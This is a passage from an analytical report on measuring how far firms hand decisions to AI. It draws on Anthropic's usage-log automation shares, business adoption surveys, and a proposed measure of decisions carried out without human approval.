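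The API's automation share may also be somewhat too high. Requests arrive with nothing linking them to earlier ones, so Claude classifies a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. If an adjuster and an agent exchanged twenty messages through an insurer's own software, the classifier might receive only the fourteenth. A single request looks more like a directive than the full conversation does.

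### The series from January 2025 to February 2026

| Data from | Automation on Claude.ai | Augmentation on Claude.ai | Automation in the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 41% (43% of classifiable conversations) | 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | about 44% | 53% | lower |

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the Claude.ai sample in the space of about eight months, to August 2025, and that automation overtook augmentation for the first time. They suggested that this happened because better models needed fewer corrections, or because users had learned to trust them with whole tasks. The first explanation fits the threshold account better, and the second looks more like the gradual learning in an epidemic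 model.

Three months later the directive share had fallen back to 32%. In February 2026 augmentation on Claude.ai rose another percentage point, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. The table's 44% for automation is based on the assumption that about 3% of conversations still fitted no pattern.

The introduction to Anthropic's March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, says that augmentation increased slightly in both Claude.ai and the API, while a later passage says that automation in the API decreased sharply. Both can be true only if many more API records fitted neither category. PPC Land attributes the drop in automation to a change in how workflows are classified. Another possible cause is that Claude Code had by then become a large part of the API sample, and a person usually steers its sessions, unlike those of an invoice system that runs overnight.

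In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's index page still listed 26 June 2026 as its last update. The main text of Anthropic's June report doesn't give a new overall automation share, so the comparable figures effectively end in February.

Stacked Stories, a personal blog that analysed the published data, concluded that organisations leaned into automation in 2025 and then moved towards a mixture of human and AI work. That is a natural reading of the Claude.ai column, but the column mostly describes consumers. In November 2025, only 46% of Claude.ai conversations were about work, while 35% were personal and 19% were coursework. The API column is better evidence about organisations, but it has too few data points to establish that they changed course.

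The February figures also provide a small test of the threshold account. Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, just after the November sample, but automation on Claude.ai did not jump. This is only weak evidence against thresholds, because a firm that found the new model good enough to run a whole function would probably connect it to its own systems through the API rather than ask staff to type more commands into a chat window.

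### A new classifier can move the share as much as users do

Anthropic has repeatedly changed the model that sorts the conversations. It used Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the early 2025 data, Sonnet 4 for August and Sonnet 4.5 for November. To check the effect of the first change, Appel and colleagues re-sorted the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7. The automation share was 45% with Sonnet 3.7 and 49% with Sonnet 4.

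The users and conversations were identical, so the classifier alone accounts for those four points. The fall from August to November 2025 was also four points, and Anthropic changed the classifier between those dates too. Anthropic's January report mentions this in a footnote and says such effects tend to be modest. A four-point effect is modest compared with a change from 27% to 39%, but it could account for the whole fall from August to November. The report also says that product changes, including file creation and persistent memory, may have made use more collaborative.

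The four-point drop is weak evidence about the speed of handover because it is about as likely if handover will be fast as if it will be slow, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Reclassifying a fixed set of old conversations with each new classifier would help a great deal, because it would measure the effect of changing the classifier before anyone interpreted the trend.

### When work moves between products

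Programmers have been moving their work from chat to agents. According to Anthropic's March report, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API between August 2025 and February 2026. This kind of shift can raise the total automation share even when the share within each product falls.

Suppose an AI supplier has two products, a chat product and an agent product, and handles 1,000 sessions in each of two years (the figures are invented):

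| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 900 sessions, 45% automated | 500 sessions, 42% automated |
| Agent | 100 sessions, 80% automated | 500 sessions, 76% automated |
| All sessions | 1,000 sessions, 48.5% automated | 1,000 sessions, 59% automated |

In year one, 405 chat sessions and 80 agent sessions are automated, for a total of 485. In year two, the figures are 210 and 380, for a total of 590. Chat users and agent users both delegate a smaller share of their sessions in year two, but the overall automated share rises by 10.5 points because so much work has moved from chat to agents, where people delegate more.

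Applying the year-two shares to the year-one mix of products separates the two effects. That gives 0.9 × 42% plus 0.1 × 76%, or 45.4%. So the change within products lowered the share by 3.1 points, and the move between products raised it by 13.6 points.

The 59% total is the right figure for how much work people now delegate, and moving to agents is one of the main ways a handover would happen. Explaining the figure requires the split. A reader who saw only the total might attribute it to a more capable model, even though the agent's users had become a little more hands-on.

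Moves between products can also distort the share within a single product. Say that 40 of every 100 chat sessions are coding, that 60% of those are automated, and that 35% of the other 60 are. The overall share is then 45%. If half of the coding sessions leave for an agent, 80 sessions remain, of which 33 are automated, and the chat share falls to 41%. The remaining users do everything exactly as before, and the programmers who left may be delegating more than ever. (If coding had been less automated than other chats, its departure would have raised the share instead.)

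The Index can't be used to calculate a combined automation share for Anthropic's own products. It samples a million records each from Claude.ai and the API, regardless of actual traffic, so averaging their two shares wouldn't give the combined share. Because the sample sizes are fixed, they also don't show growth in use. If the number of sessions doubled while the automation share fell from 49% to 45%, the number of automated sessions would rise by 84%.

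### New users and school holidays

Newcomers delegate more than experienced users do. In the February 2026 data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to have a directive conversation, PPC Land reports. This surprised Anthropic, which had suggested a year earlier that sophisticated users might automate more. The experienced users may be an unusual group, since early adopters are often technical and people who got little out of Claude have left.

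Part of the gap comes from what newcomers ask for. Tasks such as checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party have the newest users, and checking a score rarely takes several exchanges. Anthropic ran an advertising campaign around the Super Bowl at the time of the February sample, and sign-ups rose. If newcomers went from 50% to 60% of conversations, the directive share would rise by about 0.9 percentage points even if nobody changed their habits. That increase is too small to explain the swings in 2025, but it is as large as the change from November to February.

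Automation shares also vary by country. After adjusting for the kinds of task, Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with little Claude use tend to delegate whole tasks, while people in countries with heavy use tend to collaborate with it more. A high automation share is therefore not a reliable sign that AI use has matured.

The time of year also affects usage data. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because students in several countries were on holiday. Each seven-day sample contains one weekend, so weekly patterns don't distort comparisons between samples, but school holidays and tax deadlines can.

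### What changed in June 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 report covers April and May, and replaces the seven-day samples with continuous sampling of a slice of each day's conversations. It also reports chat and Cowork together. These changes break the series. The automation share still means directive conversations plus feedback loops, but the earlier Claude.ai figures describe mainly chat, while the new ones also include Cowork, an agent that can work on its own for hours.

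The continuous sample is better for testing causes. If Anthropic released a new model, a researcher could compare usage that week with the week before, instead of comparing November with February and guessing what else changed in between.

The June report also relies more on AI autonomy, a measure that Anthropic's January report introduced. It rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The January report distinguishes autonomy from automation with the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. The user hands over the whole task, so it counts as automation, but Claude has little to decide, so autonomy is low. At the insurer, "write the refusal letter" scores lower on autonomy than "decide what to do about this claim", although both are directives.

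Automation share and autonomy can rank products in opposite orders. In November 2025, the API had much more automation than Claude.ai but slightly less autonomy on average, because firms were mostly giving it narrow, well-specified jobs. Autonomy is the more relevant measure because handover concerns operating decisions. On Claude.ai, autonomy barely changed between November and February, rising from 3.38 to 3.41.

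### Claude Code against chat

The June report finds that Claude has more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, by an average of 0.37 points. Autonomy is higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared, and the gap for scripts and snippets of code is 0.53 points. A gap of 0.37 would result, for example, if Claude had one step more autonomy in 37 of every 100 sessions. The average treats every step on the scale as equally large, though a step from 4 to 5 may matter more to a firm than one from 1 to 2.

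Anthropic splits this gap much as the worked example above splits the rise in automation. About a third comes from the mix of work, since people build more apps with Claude Code and ask for fewer explanations. The other two thirds, about 0.25 points, come from people delegating the same tasks more fully.

Blog posts are the clearest example. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt, even though the requests are similar. A single prompt might contain a page of instructions, so the user didn't necessarily do less thinking, but Claude made the choices along the way without further guidance.

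Model ability could explain some of the gap in handover between Claude Code and chat or Cowork, because Opus models, Anthropic's strongest, handle 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. If ability explained the whole gap, it should disappear between sessions that use the same model, but 0.26 points of it remain among sessions that use the mid-range Sonnet models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

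A company that designs an agent to keep working after one prompt gets more delegation than one that puts the same model in a chat window. This gives some support to the deliberate-choice account, which includes the decisions of product makers. But people who open Claude Code may already have wanted to delegate. A better test would give the same people the same tasks and assign the product at random.

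Anthropic also linked about 9,700 users' sessions to their survey answers. Users with a higher automation share tended to say that AI could already do more of their work. They may have learned this by handing over whole tasks and seeing the results, which is the explanation a threshold theorist would prefer. Someone who stresses choice would prefer the explanation that they already believed it and delegated for that reason. A single survey can't show which explanation is right.

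### Who decides what to do, and who decides how

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to counting decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, all with a person present. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning (what to do, which approach to take, when the work is finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write), and attributed it to the user or to Claude.

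On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In an insurer's claims department, this would be like managers setting the rules for what to pay while AI agents work through the files. Most of the operating decisions in the working definition of handover are execution decisions, such as whether to pay a particular claim. A department could therefore be largely handed over while people still made most of the plans.

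When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, each prompt led to about 16 actions, such as reading a file or running a command. When the user kept control of execution, each prompt led to about eight. A typical prompt from a novice in the subject led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. On Claude.ai, by contrast, long-standing users delegate less than newcomers, so growing experience may not push the automation share in one direction.

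### What the logs leave out

The Index covers one supplier's customers, and they are not typical of the workforce. Computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of US employment. Many firms also use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and the API sample excludes that use. If a large insurer moved its claims system from Anthropic's API to one of those services, automation in the Index might fall even though the insurer was automating as much work as before.

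Data from other AI suppliers would show which patterns are specific to Claude. Anthropic and Microsoft both find more use for schoolwork in poorer countries and more leisure use in richer ones, according to Anthropic's January report. This agreement is some evidence that Claude sorts conversations by purpose correctly, but it doesn't test how Claude sorts them into automation and augmentation.

Session data also don't show how much of its work each firm has handed over to AI. A rise in automated sessions could come from one insurer handing over its whole claims department or from a thousand insurers each automating their meeting notes. The working definition of a fast handover refers to most operating decisions in leading firms, but the published data don't identify firms or count decisions made without Claude.

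Anthropic has begun to study firms separately. For *Working with AI* (2026), its economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around it, which can't be seen in session logs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares the hours that agents and employees work there. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Other firms could calculate the same ratio, although an agent hour may involve many decisions or hardly any.

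Finally, the logs don't show what happens after a session ends. If Claude drafts a refusal letter, the logs don't show whether the adjuster sends it unread, rewrites it or throws it away. A session also counts as automated when the user asks Claude to take over a task, even if Claude doesn't complete it. In the November 2025 sample, Claude judged that it had succeeded at only 49% of API tasks, compared with 67% of those on Claude.ai. Claude sees only one exchange of each API session, which may make success harder to recognise. Whether anyone approves or interrupts the AI's actions is a separate measurement.

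### What a fast handover would look like in this series

The automation share on Claude.ai could stay near 45% or even fall during a fast handover, because firms would move the work that is easiest to delegate out of the chat app and into AI connected to their own systems. The API's automation share is not much more helpful, because it was already about 75% in November 2025 and can rise by only about 25 points.

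The mix of work in API traffic should change much more. In November 2025, office and administrative tasks made up 13% of API records, up three percentage points since August, and building and maintaining invoice systems made up about 0.25%. In the three months to February, the shares of automated sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled. In a fast handover, the shares of such work would keep doubling in one business function after another, while total traffic also grew. Four doublings in a row would raise a share from 0.25% to 4%, though fewer would leave it small.

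Autonomy, as rated by the same classifier, should also rise for the same kind of output in the same product. If the median blog post in chat fell from 13 rounds to two, the drop would be hard to attribute to new users or a change in the mix of work.

Claude's share of decisions has the most room to grow in planning, where it was about 30% in Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. If that share followed the fast logistic curve used earlier, which climbs from 10% to 90% in three years, it would reach about 65% after one year and 89% after two. On the ten-year curve, it would reach about 40% and then 51%. Repeating the study once with the same classifier could be enough to tell which curve the share is following, at least for software.

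But the study covers only sessions with a person present. In a fast handover, more of the work would run unattended, and the remaining sessions might be those that still needed a person to plan them. Users could still make 70% of the planning decisions in those sessions while agents took over most decisions overall. The amount of unattended work would then be more informative than anything in the interactive sessions. Anthropic says that unattended work is already a substantial share of Claude Code activity, and that finding a way to measure it is a priority.

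## Read surveys of how many firms deploy AI agents

Unlike usage logs, surveys ask firms directly, but their estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from 25% to 89%. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), compares three of the best-known figures and concludes that there is no single adoption rate because each figure measures something different. The headline figures count any use of AI, including an adjuster's chatbot, so they don't show how many firms deploy agents.

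### Four ways of counting a user

The lowest figure comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In the fortnight to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of respondents said they had used AI in some business function, according to a table of Census data on *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a web page by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million, so each is asked once every twelve weeks. About 20,000 reply, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve.

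The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives businesses a list of AI technologies and counts the businesses that use at least one. Among those with ten or more employees, the share rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Among smaller businesses it was 28%. Most businesses have fewer than ten employees, so including them would bring the British figure close to the American one.

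Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, measures AI use by searching the receipts and bills of more than 85,000 American customers rather than surveying them. It counts a firm as a user in any month in which the firm paid for an AI product. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the share of these firms counted as users was 55.9% in September 2026 and 56.8% in October. Exaggeration and bad memory don't affect payment records, but the records miss free tools and employees' personal accounts, so Ramp thinks it undercounts.

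Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms. The summary of the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but that figure is for Ramp's customers. In the Census survey, only about a quarter of American firms said they had used AI at all that month.

The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people online in 97 countries for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of the respondents, 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, and over a third work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, which corrects for over-representing some countries but not for over-representing large firms.

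| | Who answers | What counts as use | How firms count | Latest figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | About 20,000 US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Each firm represents firms, whatever their size | 25.0% (to 1 November) |
| ONS | UK businesses with ten or more employees | At least one AI technology from a list | Share of businesses in that size range | 35% (June) |
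| Ramp | Nobody; payment records of over 85,000 US customers | A payment for AI that month | Each customer counts once | 56.8% (October) |
| McKinsey survey | 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations | Regular use in at least one function | Each person counts, weighted by country | 89% (May and June) |

### Weighting explains only part of the gap

According to Allen's figures, 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms provide only 27% of jobs. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees provide 56%. Large firms also use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six Census rounds up to 4 October 2026 and found that 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The rate was 34% for firms with 100 to 249 employees, 28% for those with 50 to 99, and between 21% and 24% for each smaller group.

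Weighting each group's rate by its share of firms gives about 23%, while weighting the same answers by share of jobs gives about 34%. The second figure is probably too low, because the top group lumps a firm of 300 people together with one of 300,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by researchers at the Bureau, uses data on individual firms and reports that AI users made up 18% of firms in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% weighted by employment.

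Allen compares the Census figure of 18% with the Survey of Business Uncertainty, a survey of American executives that put employment-weighted adoption at 78% in November 2025. He thinks the mix of firms and the unit of analysis are probably the biggest source of the difference. But weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points, so most of the gap must have another source.

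Allen's other candidates therefore deserve more attention. People who fill in the Census form may think it refers only to substantial use, and 10% or 11% of them say they don't know. Executives may feel pressure to report using AI because it makes a firm look efficient. They may also truthfully answer yes on the basis of very little use, such as asking a chatbot to tidy up a speech. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI, but that the executives' own use averages 1.5 hours a week.

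The employment-weighted figure is more relevant than the firm-weighted one because the working definition of handover refers to leading firms. The firm-weighted figure mostly describes tiny businesses, since 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees.

### The question changed in November 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". From 17 November it asked about AI use in "any of its business functions". An insurer whose marketing team wrote advertisements with AI might have answered no in September and yes in December without changing how it used AI.

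*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the overall rate of AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, then jumped to about 18% under the broader question. No simple correction can join the two parts of the series. Allen found that the jump multiplied the rate by about 2.6 in manufacturing but by only about 1.5 in professional services, perhaps because factories use AI more in the office than on the production line. The Bureau also has no overlapping data to measure the effect of the change. A government shutdown stopped collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

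Because of its size and timing, this break could be mistaken for a fast handover. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate went from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. Readers could also have made the opposite mistake. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo published a chart that seemed to show adoption falling at large companies, but Willison's update shows adoption in the same group rising by about ten points between February and October 2026.

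### "Super Intelligence" from October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the Bureau began asking whether businesses used "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. An executive order required the new name. The Bureau changed the examples at the same time. The old ones included machine learning and voice recognition, while the new ones include marketing, coding, customer service and pricing.

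The last result under the old wording was 24.6%. The first under the new wording, for the fortnight to 18 October, was 24.2%, and the second was 25.0%. Because successive rounds go to different panels of businesses, it is better to compare each panel's answers with its own from twelve weeks earlier than to read these figures as a small dip and recovery.

| Panel's latest period ends | Share using "SI" | Same panel twelve weeks earlier, asked about "AI" | Rise |
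|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | 24.2% | 21.8% | 2.4 points |
| 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | 22.4% | 2.6 points |

In the six rounds before the change, the rise over twelve weeks averaged 2.5 points. The new wording therefore had no visible effect on the total. The strange name could still have put some people off while the new examples reminded others of AI they had forgotten, with the two effects cancelling out. The businesses that reply may also differ from round to round within a panel. If the Bureau keeps to its schedule, all six panels will have answered the new question by mid-January 2027, which will allow a firmer comparison.

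Figures for individual industries are much less steady. In health care, the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed. It had also fallen three points between two rounds in January and February, with no change in wording.

### Similar speeds at different levels

On the logistic curve used earlier, the odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a constant factor each year. Two figures from the same series are therefore enough to estimate how long the climb from 10% to 90% would take:

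$$T = \frac{t \ln 81}{\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $t$ is the number of years between them. The 81 appears because the odds at 90% are 81 times the odds at 10%.

| Series | First share | Last share | Years between | Implied climb from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 0.88 | 8.7 years |
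| Ramp, September 2025 to September 2026 | 43.8% | 55.9% | 1 | 9.0 years |
| ONS, September 2023 to June 2026 | 12% | 35% | 2.7 | 8.8 years |

The three series differ by a factor of two on how many firms use AI, but they show the number growing at nearly the same pace. This match is partly luck, since the figures are rounded and the periods differ. A reader can use any of the series to measure the pace, as long as the question and the sample stay the same. Growth in the Census series has been speeding up, and its rise since April 2026 implies a climb of about seven years.

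Firms' plans give a little advance notice of AI use. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% of firms in the Census survey expected to be using AI within six months, and by late July 2026, 21.8% were. Allen found that plans from the start of 2025 also roughly matched actual use at the end of June.

A nine-year climb is near the slow end of the working definition, but it describes the spread of any AI use. Handover could be much faster or slower.

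### Depth matters more than the number of users

Let $A$ be the share of firms that use AI, and $D$ the average share of operating decisions that AI makes at those firms. AI then makes a share $A \times D$ of operating decisions across all firms.

Suppose that 89% of firms use AI ($A$), as in McKinsey's survey, and that AI makes 2% of the decisions in those firms ($D$), which is an invented figure. AI then makes 1.8% of all decisions. If every remaining firm started using AI to the same extent, that share would rise to 2%. If the existing users instead let AI make a fifth of their decisions, it would rise to about 18% without changing the adoption rate. Among large firms, most of the remaining change has to come from $D$.

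No survey measures $D$ directly, but several measure something close to it. From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the Census Bureau added questions about AI, covering 15 business functions, to its usual ones (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing.

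Of the firms using AI, 66% used it only to augment tasks. Even if AI had taken over some task at every one of the others, those firms would make up only about 6% of all firms. The 66% counts firms, whereas the augmentation share in the logs counts sessions. An insurer with one automated invoice system and a thousand adjusters chatting with an AI would not be among the 66%, although nearly all of its sessions might be augmentation.

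Workers also use AI at firms that haven't adopted it. In the Census data, workers at 23% of firms used AI in their tasks, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. In Britain, the ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education. Much of this is probably people asking a chatbot for help, so a rise in it would be weak evidence about who makes the firm's decisions.

In Britain, the share of firms using AI nearly tripled, while the average number of AI technologies per firm using AI, a measure of depth, rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6. This count is a poor guide to handover, since an insurer could run its whole claims department on a single language model. When the ONS recently asked about depth more directly, 10% of firms using AI with ten or more employees said they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all firms of that size. Large firms were less likely than the smallest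 ones to report extensive use, but they were also much less sure of the answer.

### Where the money goes

Spending per employee is a rough measure of how deeply a firm uses AI. Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200, or over $120,000 a year, as much as a good salary. An adoption rate counts a firm at either level as one user. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Those firms are a sensible place to look for a fast handover, if one has begun.

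Kharazian also began dividing spending by department in November. Engineering accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, about four doublings in four months. A fast handover should produce doublings like these, so this is the most interesting figure in the Ramp data. But a few large customers could have caused the rise, and part of it reflects a fall in engineering's spending. A similar rise in claims handling or purchasing would be stronger evidence than more growth in support.

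*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) looks for unattended work by comparing AI use across days of the week. Agents that run without people should be as busy on Sundays as on any other day, so Sunday should have about 14% of the week's AI use. Measured in tokens, the small units of text that AI suppliers charge for, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of company card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

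This counts against a fast handover, but less than the title suggests. Use on Sundays can grow even as its share of total use falls. If total use only doubled over those three quarters, Sunday use grew by 29%. Some agents also have no work to do at weekends. An insurer's agent might pay every claim without asking anyone and still be idle on Sunday because customers file their claims on Monday.

### McKinsey's figures on agents

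McKinsey asks about agents separately. It defines them, much as this report does, as AI systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. It also distinguishes experimenting and piloting from "scaling", which makes its figures more useful than a single yes or no.

| Organisations' use of agents | Revenue of $1 billion or more, 2025 | Same, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Same, 2026 |
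|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling in at least one function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| No use of agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

The share of large firms scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points in under a year, while the share with any agents rose by only three. Most of the change came from firms that were already trying agents out, so a survey with only a yes-or-no question about agent use would not have captured it.

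The 2026 figure for large firms is based on 595 people. If McKinsey heard from about as many in 2025, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than five points, so the rise is probably real. Under the formula above, it implies a climb from 10% to 90% in a little over six years, or about five to ten years once sampling error is included. That is faster than the spread of AI use in general, but it does not by itself amount to a fast handover.

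A firm that scales agents in one function may also have handed over little of its work. An insurer that uses them for staff expenses counts as scaling agents, even if people still decide every claim. Tinkoff and colleagues found that at most 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any one function. Within a single industry, the highest figure was 31%, for software engineering at technology companies.

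Agent deployment stayed flat among smaller firms, which fits the threshold account's prediction that large firms move first. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found a similar pattern for AI in general, with use rising between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees and no significant change among smaller ones. But large firms also have more money to experiment with and perhaps face more pressure from shareholders, so these findings barely help distinguish between the three accounts.

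### More agents, no more profit

Tinkoff and colleagues also asked whether AI had added anything to the organisation's earnings before interest and tax. In 2026, 37% of respondents said it had. Tinkoff and colleagues call this about the same share as the year before, when McKinsey's summary, reposted as *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), gave 39%. A two-point difference could be due to chance. The share who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and described its value as significant also stayed at about 6%.

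A rise in agent use without a rise in profit fits Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of competition, but there are more ordinary explanations. If few firms use agents at scale in any one function, there may not yet be much profit to find. The survey question also doesn't measure growth at firms that had already reported a gain, so an insurer whose gain rose from 1% to 4% of earnings would give the same answer in both years.

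A better test of the competitive account would compare the profits of firms that scaled agents in crowded markets with those of similar firms in quiet ones. McKinsey's published figures don't allow this. (Its answers about jobs, like those in the Census and British surveys, mostly show little change so far, and they are better read alongside headcount data.)

### A checklist for the next agent survey

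New surveys about agents appear almost every week, many of them from companies that sell agents. Five questions are enough to assess most of these surveys. The table applies the questions to a 2026 survey by Genpact, a company that runs business processes for other firms, as reported in EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026). Its headline result was that 79% of respondents had AI agents in production.

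| Question | What to look for | Genpact's survey |
|---|---|---|
| How does it define an agent? | A system that carries out several steps by itself, with chatbots excluded | Respondents could count chatbots and copilots |
| Pilot or production? | Separate figures for trials, regular use and broad use | 79% "in production", with no published minimum; 20% use agents broadly and consistently across functions |
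| Who answers? | People who can see the work, at firms chosen to represent a known group | Senior decision-makers at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue |
| Who sells the product? | A surveyor with nothing to gain from a high or low figure | Genpact promotes its own approach to running firms with agents |
| How large is the sample? | Enough people in the group the headline describes | 2,005 in total, but only about 118 per industry on average |

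The definition of "agent" is the largest source of error in these surveys. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 79% told Genpact they had agents in production, but only 73% told McKinsey they used agents at all, even in experiments. Some companies may have started using agents between the two surveys, but the simplest explanation is that many of Genpact's respondents were counting chatbots.

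Genpact sells help with AI agents, so it benefits from a high figure for adoption, which makes hesitant customers feel they are behind, and from a low figure for success, which makes them feel they need help. Its survey reports both. Only 9% of respondents had completed a significant change in how their company operates, and 15% had fully connected their measures of AI's value to specific lines in the accounts. Those results may well be accurate, but Genpact had no reason to look hard for mistakes in them.

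The sample is large enough to estimate the totals, with a margin of error of about two points, but the margin for a typical single industry would be about seven. McKinsey's breakdown of agent use by industry is even less precise, since it includes just 44 people from insurance. If 15% of insurers were scaling agents, a sample that small could show 5% or 25%.

The 20% is more useful than the 79% for judging handover. A company whose agents made most of the operating decisions would presumably say it used them broadly, so at most roughly 20% of these companies could have got that far. Genpact's figures don't measure how often people still approve what the agents do, so they don't show whether any company has. If Genpact asked the same kind of people the same question in 2027 and the 20% had become 50%, the rise would be worth taking seriously despite the survey's faults, because most of those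 faults would be present in both years.

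## Measure how many decisions are carried out without human approval

The basic measure of how far the handover has gone is the share of a firm's decisions that are carried out without human approval, which can be called the unapproved share. Surveying firms about their use of agents is not enough, because an insurer could truthfully answer that it uses them in every department while a person still approves each payment.

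This measure is a share of all the firm's decisions, including those that people make themselves. If agents handle a fifth of an insurer's claims and pay 95% of those without sign-off, the insurer pays 19% of all its claims without sign-off. Most published figures cover only what agents do, like the 95% here, so they must be multiplied by the agents' share of the firm's work to describe the whole firm.

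Decisions made under a standing permission count as unapproved. If an adjuster tells an agent once to pay every claim under $500, the adjuster has approved a policy, but nobody looks at the individual payments before the money leaves.

### Counting claims or counting money

Suppose that agents process all of an insurer's claims, and that adjusters sign off only the medium and large ones (the figures are invented):

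| Size of claim | Number | Average amount | Total | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 950 | $200 | $190,000 | No |
| Medium | 40 | $15,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| Large | 10 | $111,000 | $1,110,000 | Yes |
| All | 1,000 | $1,900 | $1,900,000 | |

The agents decide 95% of the claims without approval, but those claims involve only 10% of the money. A general formula covers both figures:

$$U = \frac{\text{sum of } w \text{ over unapproved decisions}}{\text{sum of } w \text{ over all decisions}}$$

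Here $w$ is the weight of a decision. Setting every weight to 1 gives the plain count, and setting it to the amount claimed gives the share of money claimed. The amount claimed works better than the amount paid, because weighting by the amount paid would give a refused claim zero weight, however much it matters to the customer.

Now suppose the insurer also lets the agents pay medium claims by themselves. The plain count rises from 95% to 99%, which looks like the end of a nearly complete handover, but the share of money rises from 10% to 42%. If that took a year, the earlier logistic-curve formula would imply a climb from 10% to 90% in about 2.4 years, which is a fast handover.

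The weights can also allow for reversibility. Say the insurer could recover 25% of the money it pays out by mistake on small claims, which are hardly worth pursuing, and 80% on the others. Counting only the money it couldn't recover, the small claims weigh $142,500 and the rest $342,000. Under the original rules, the unapproved share is then 29%, almost three times the share of money. This weighting is closer to what matters, but it depends on recovery rates that the insurer may have had to guess. Because a convenient choice of weights can make almost any policy look cautious, a firm that reports a weighted figure should publish the plain count beside it.

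### What agents do without asking

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) comes close to measuring the share of decisions carried out without human approval, though mostly for software. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API, where a tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. The calls come from thousands of customers, but each is seen in isolation. Claude itself judged how risky each call was and whether a person was involved. The paper also uses whole sessions from Claude Code, which are mostly programming.

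| Measure | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User lets Claude act without any manual approval | Claude Code sessions | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions |
| User interrupts Claude | Claude Code turns | 5% at around 10 sessions; about 9% among experienced users |
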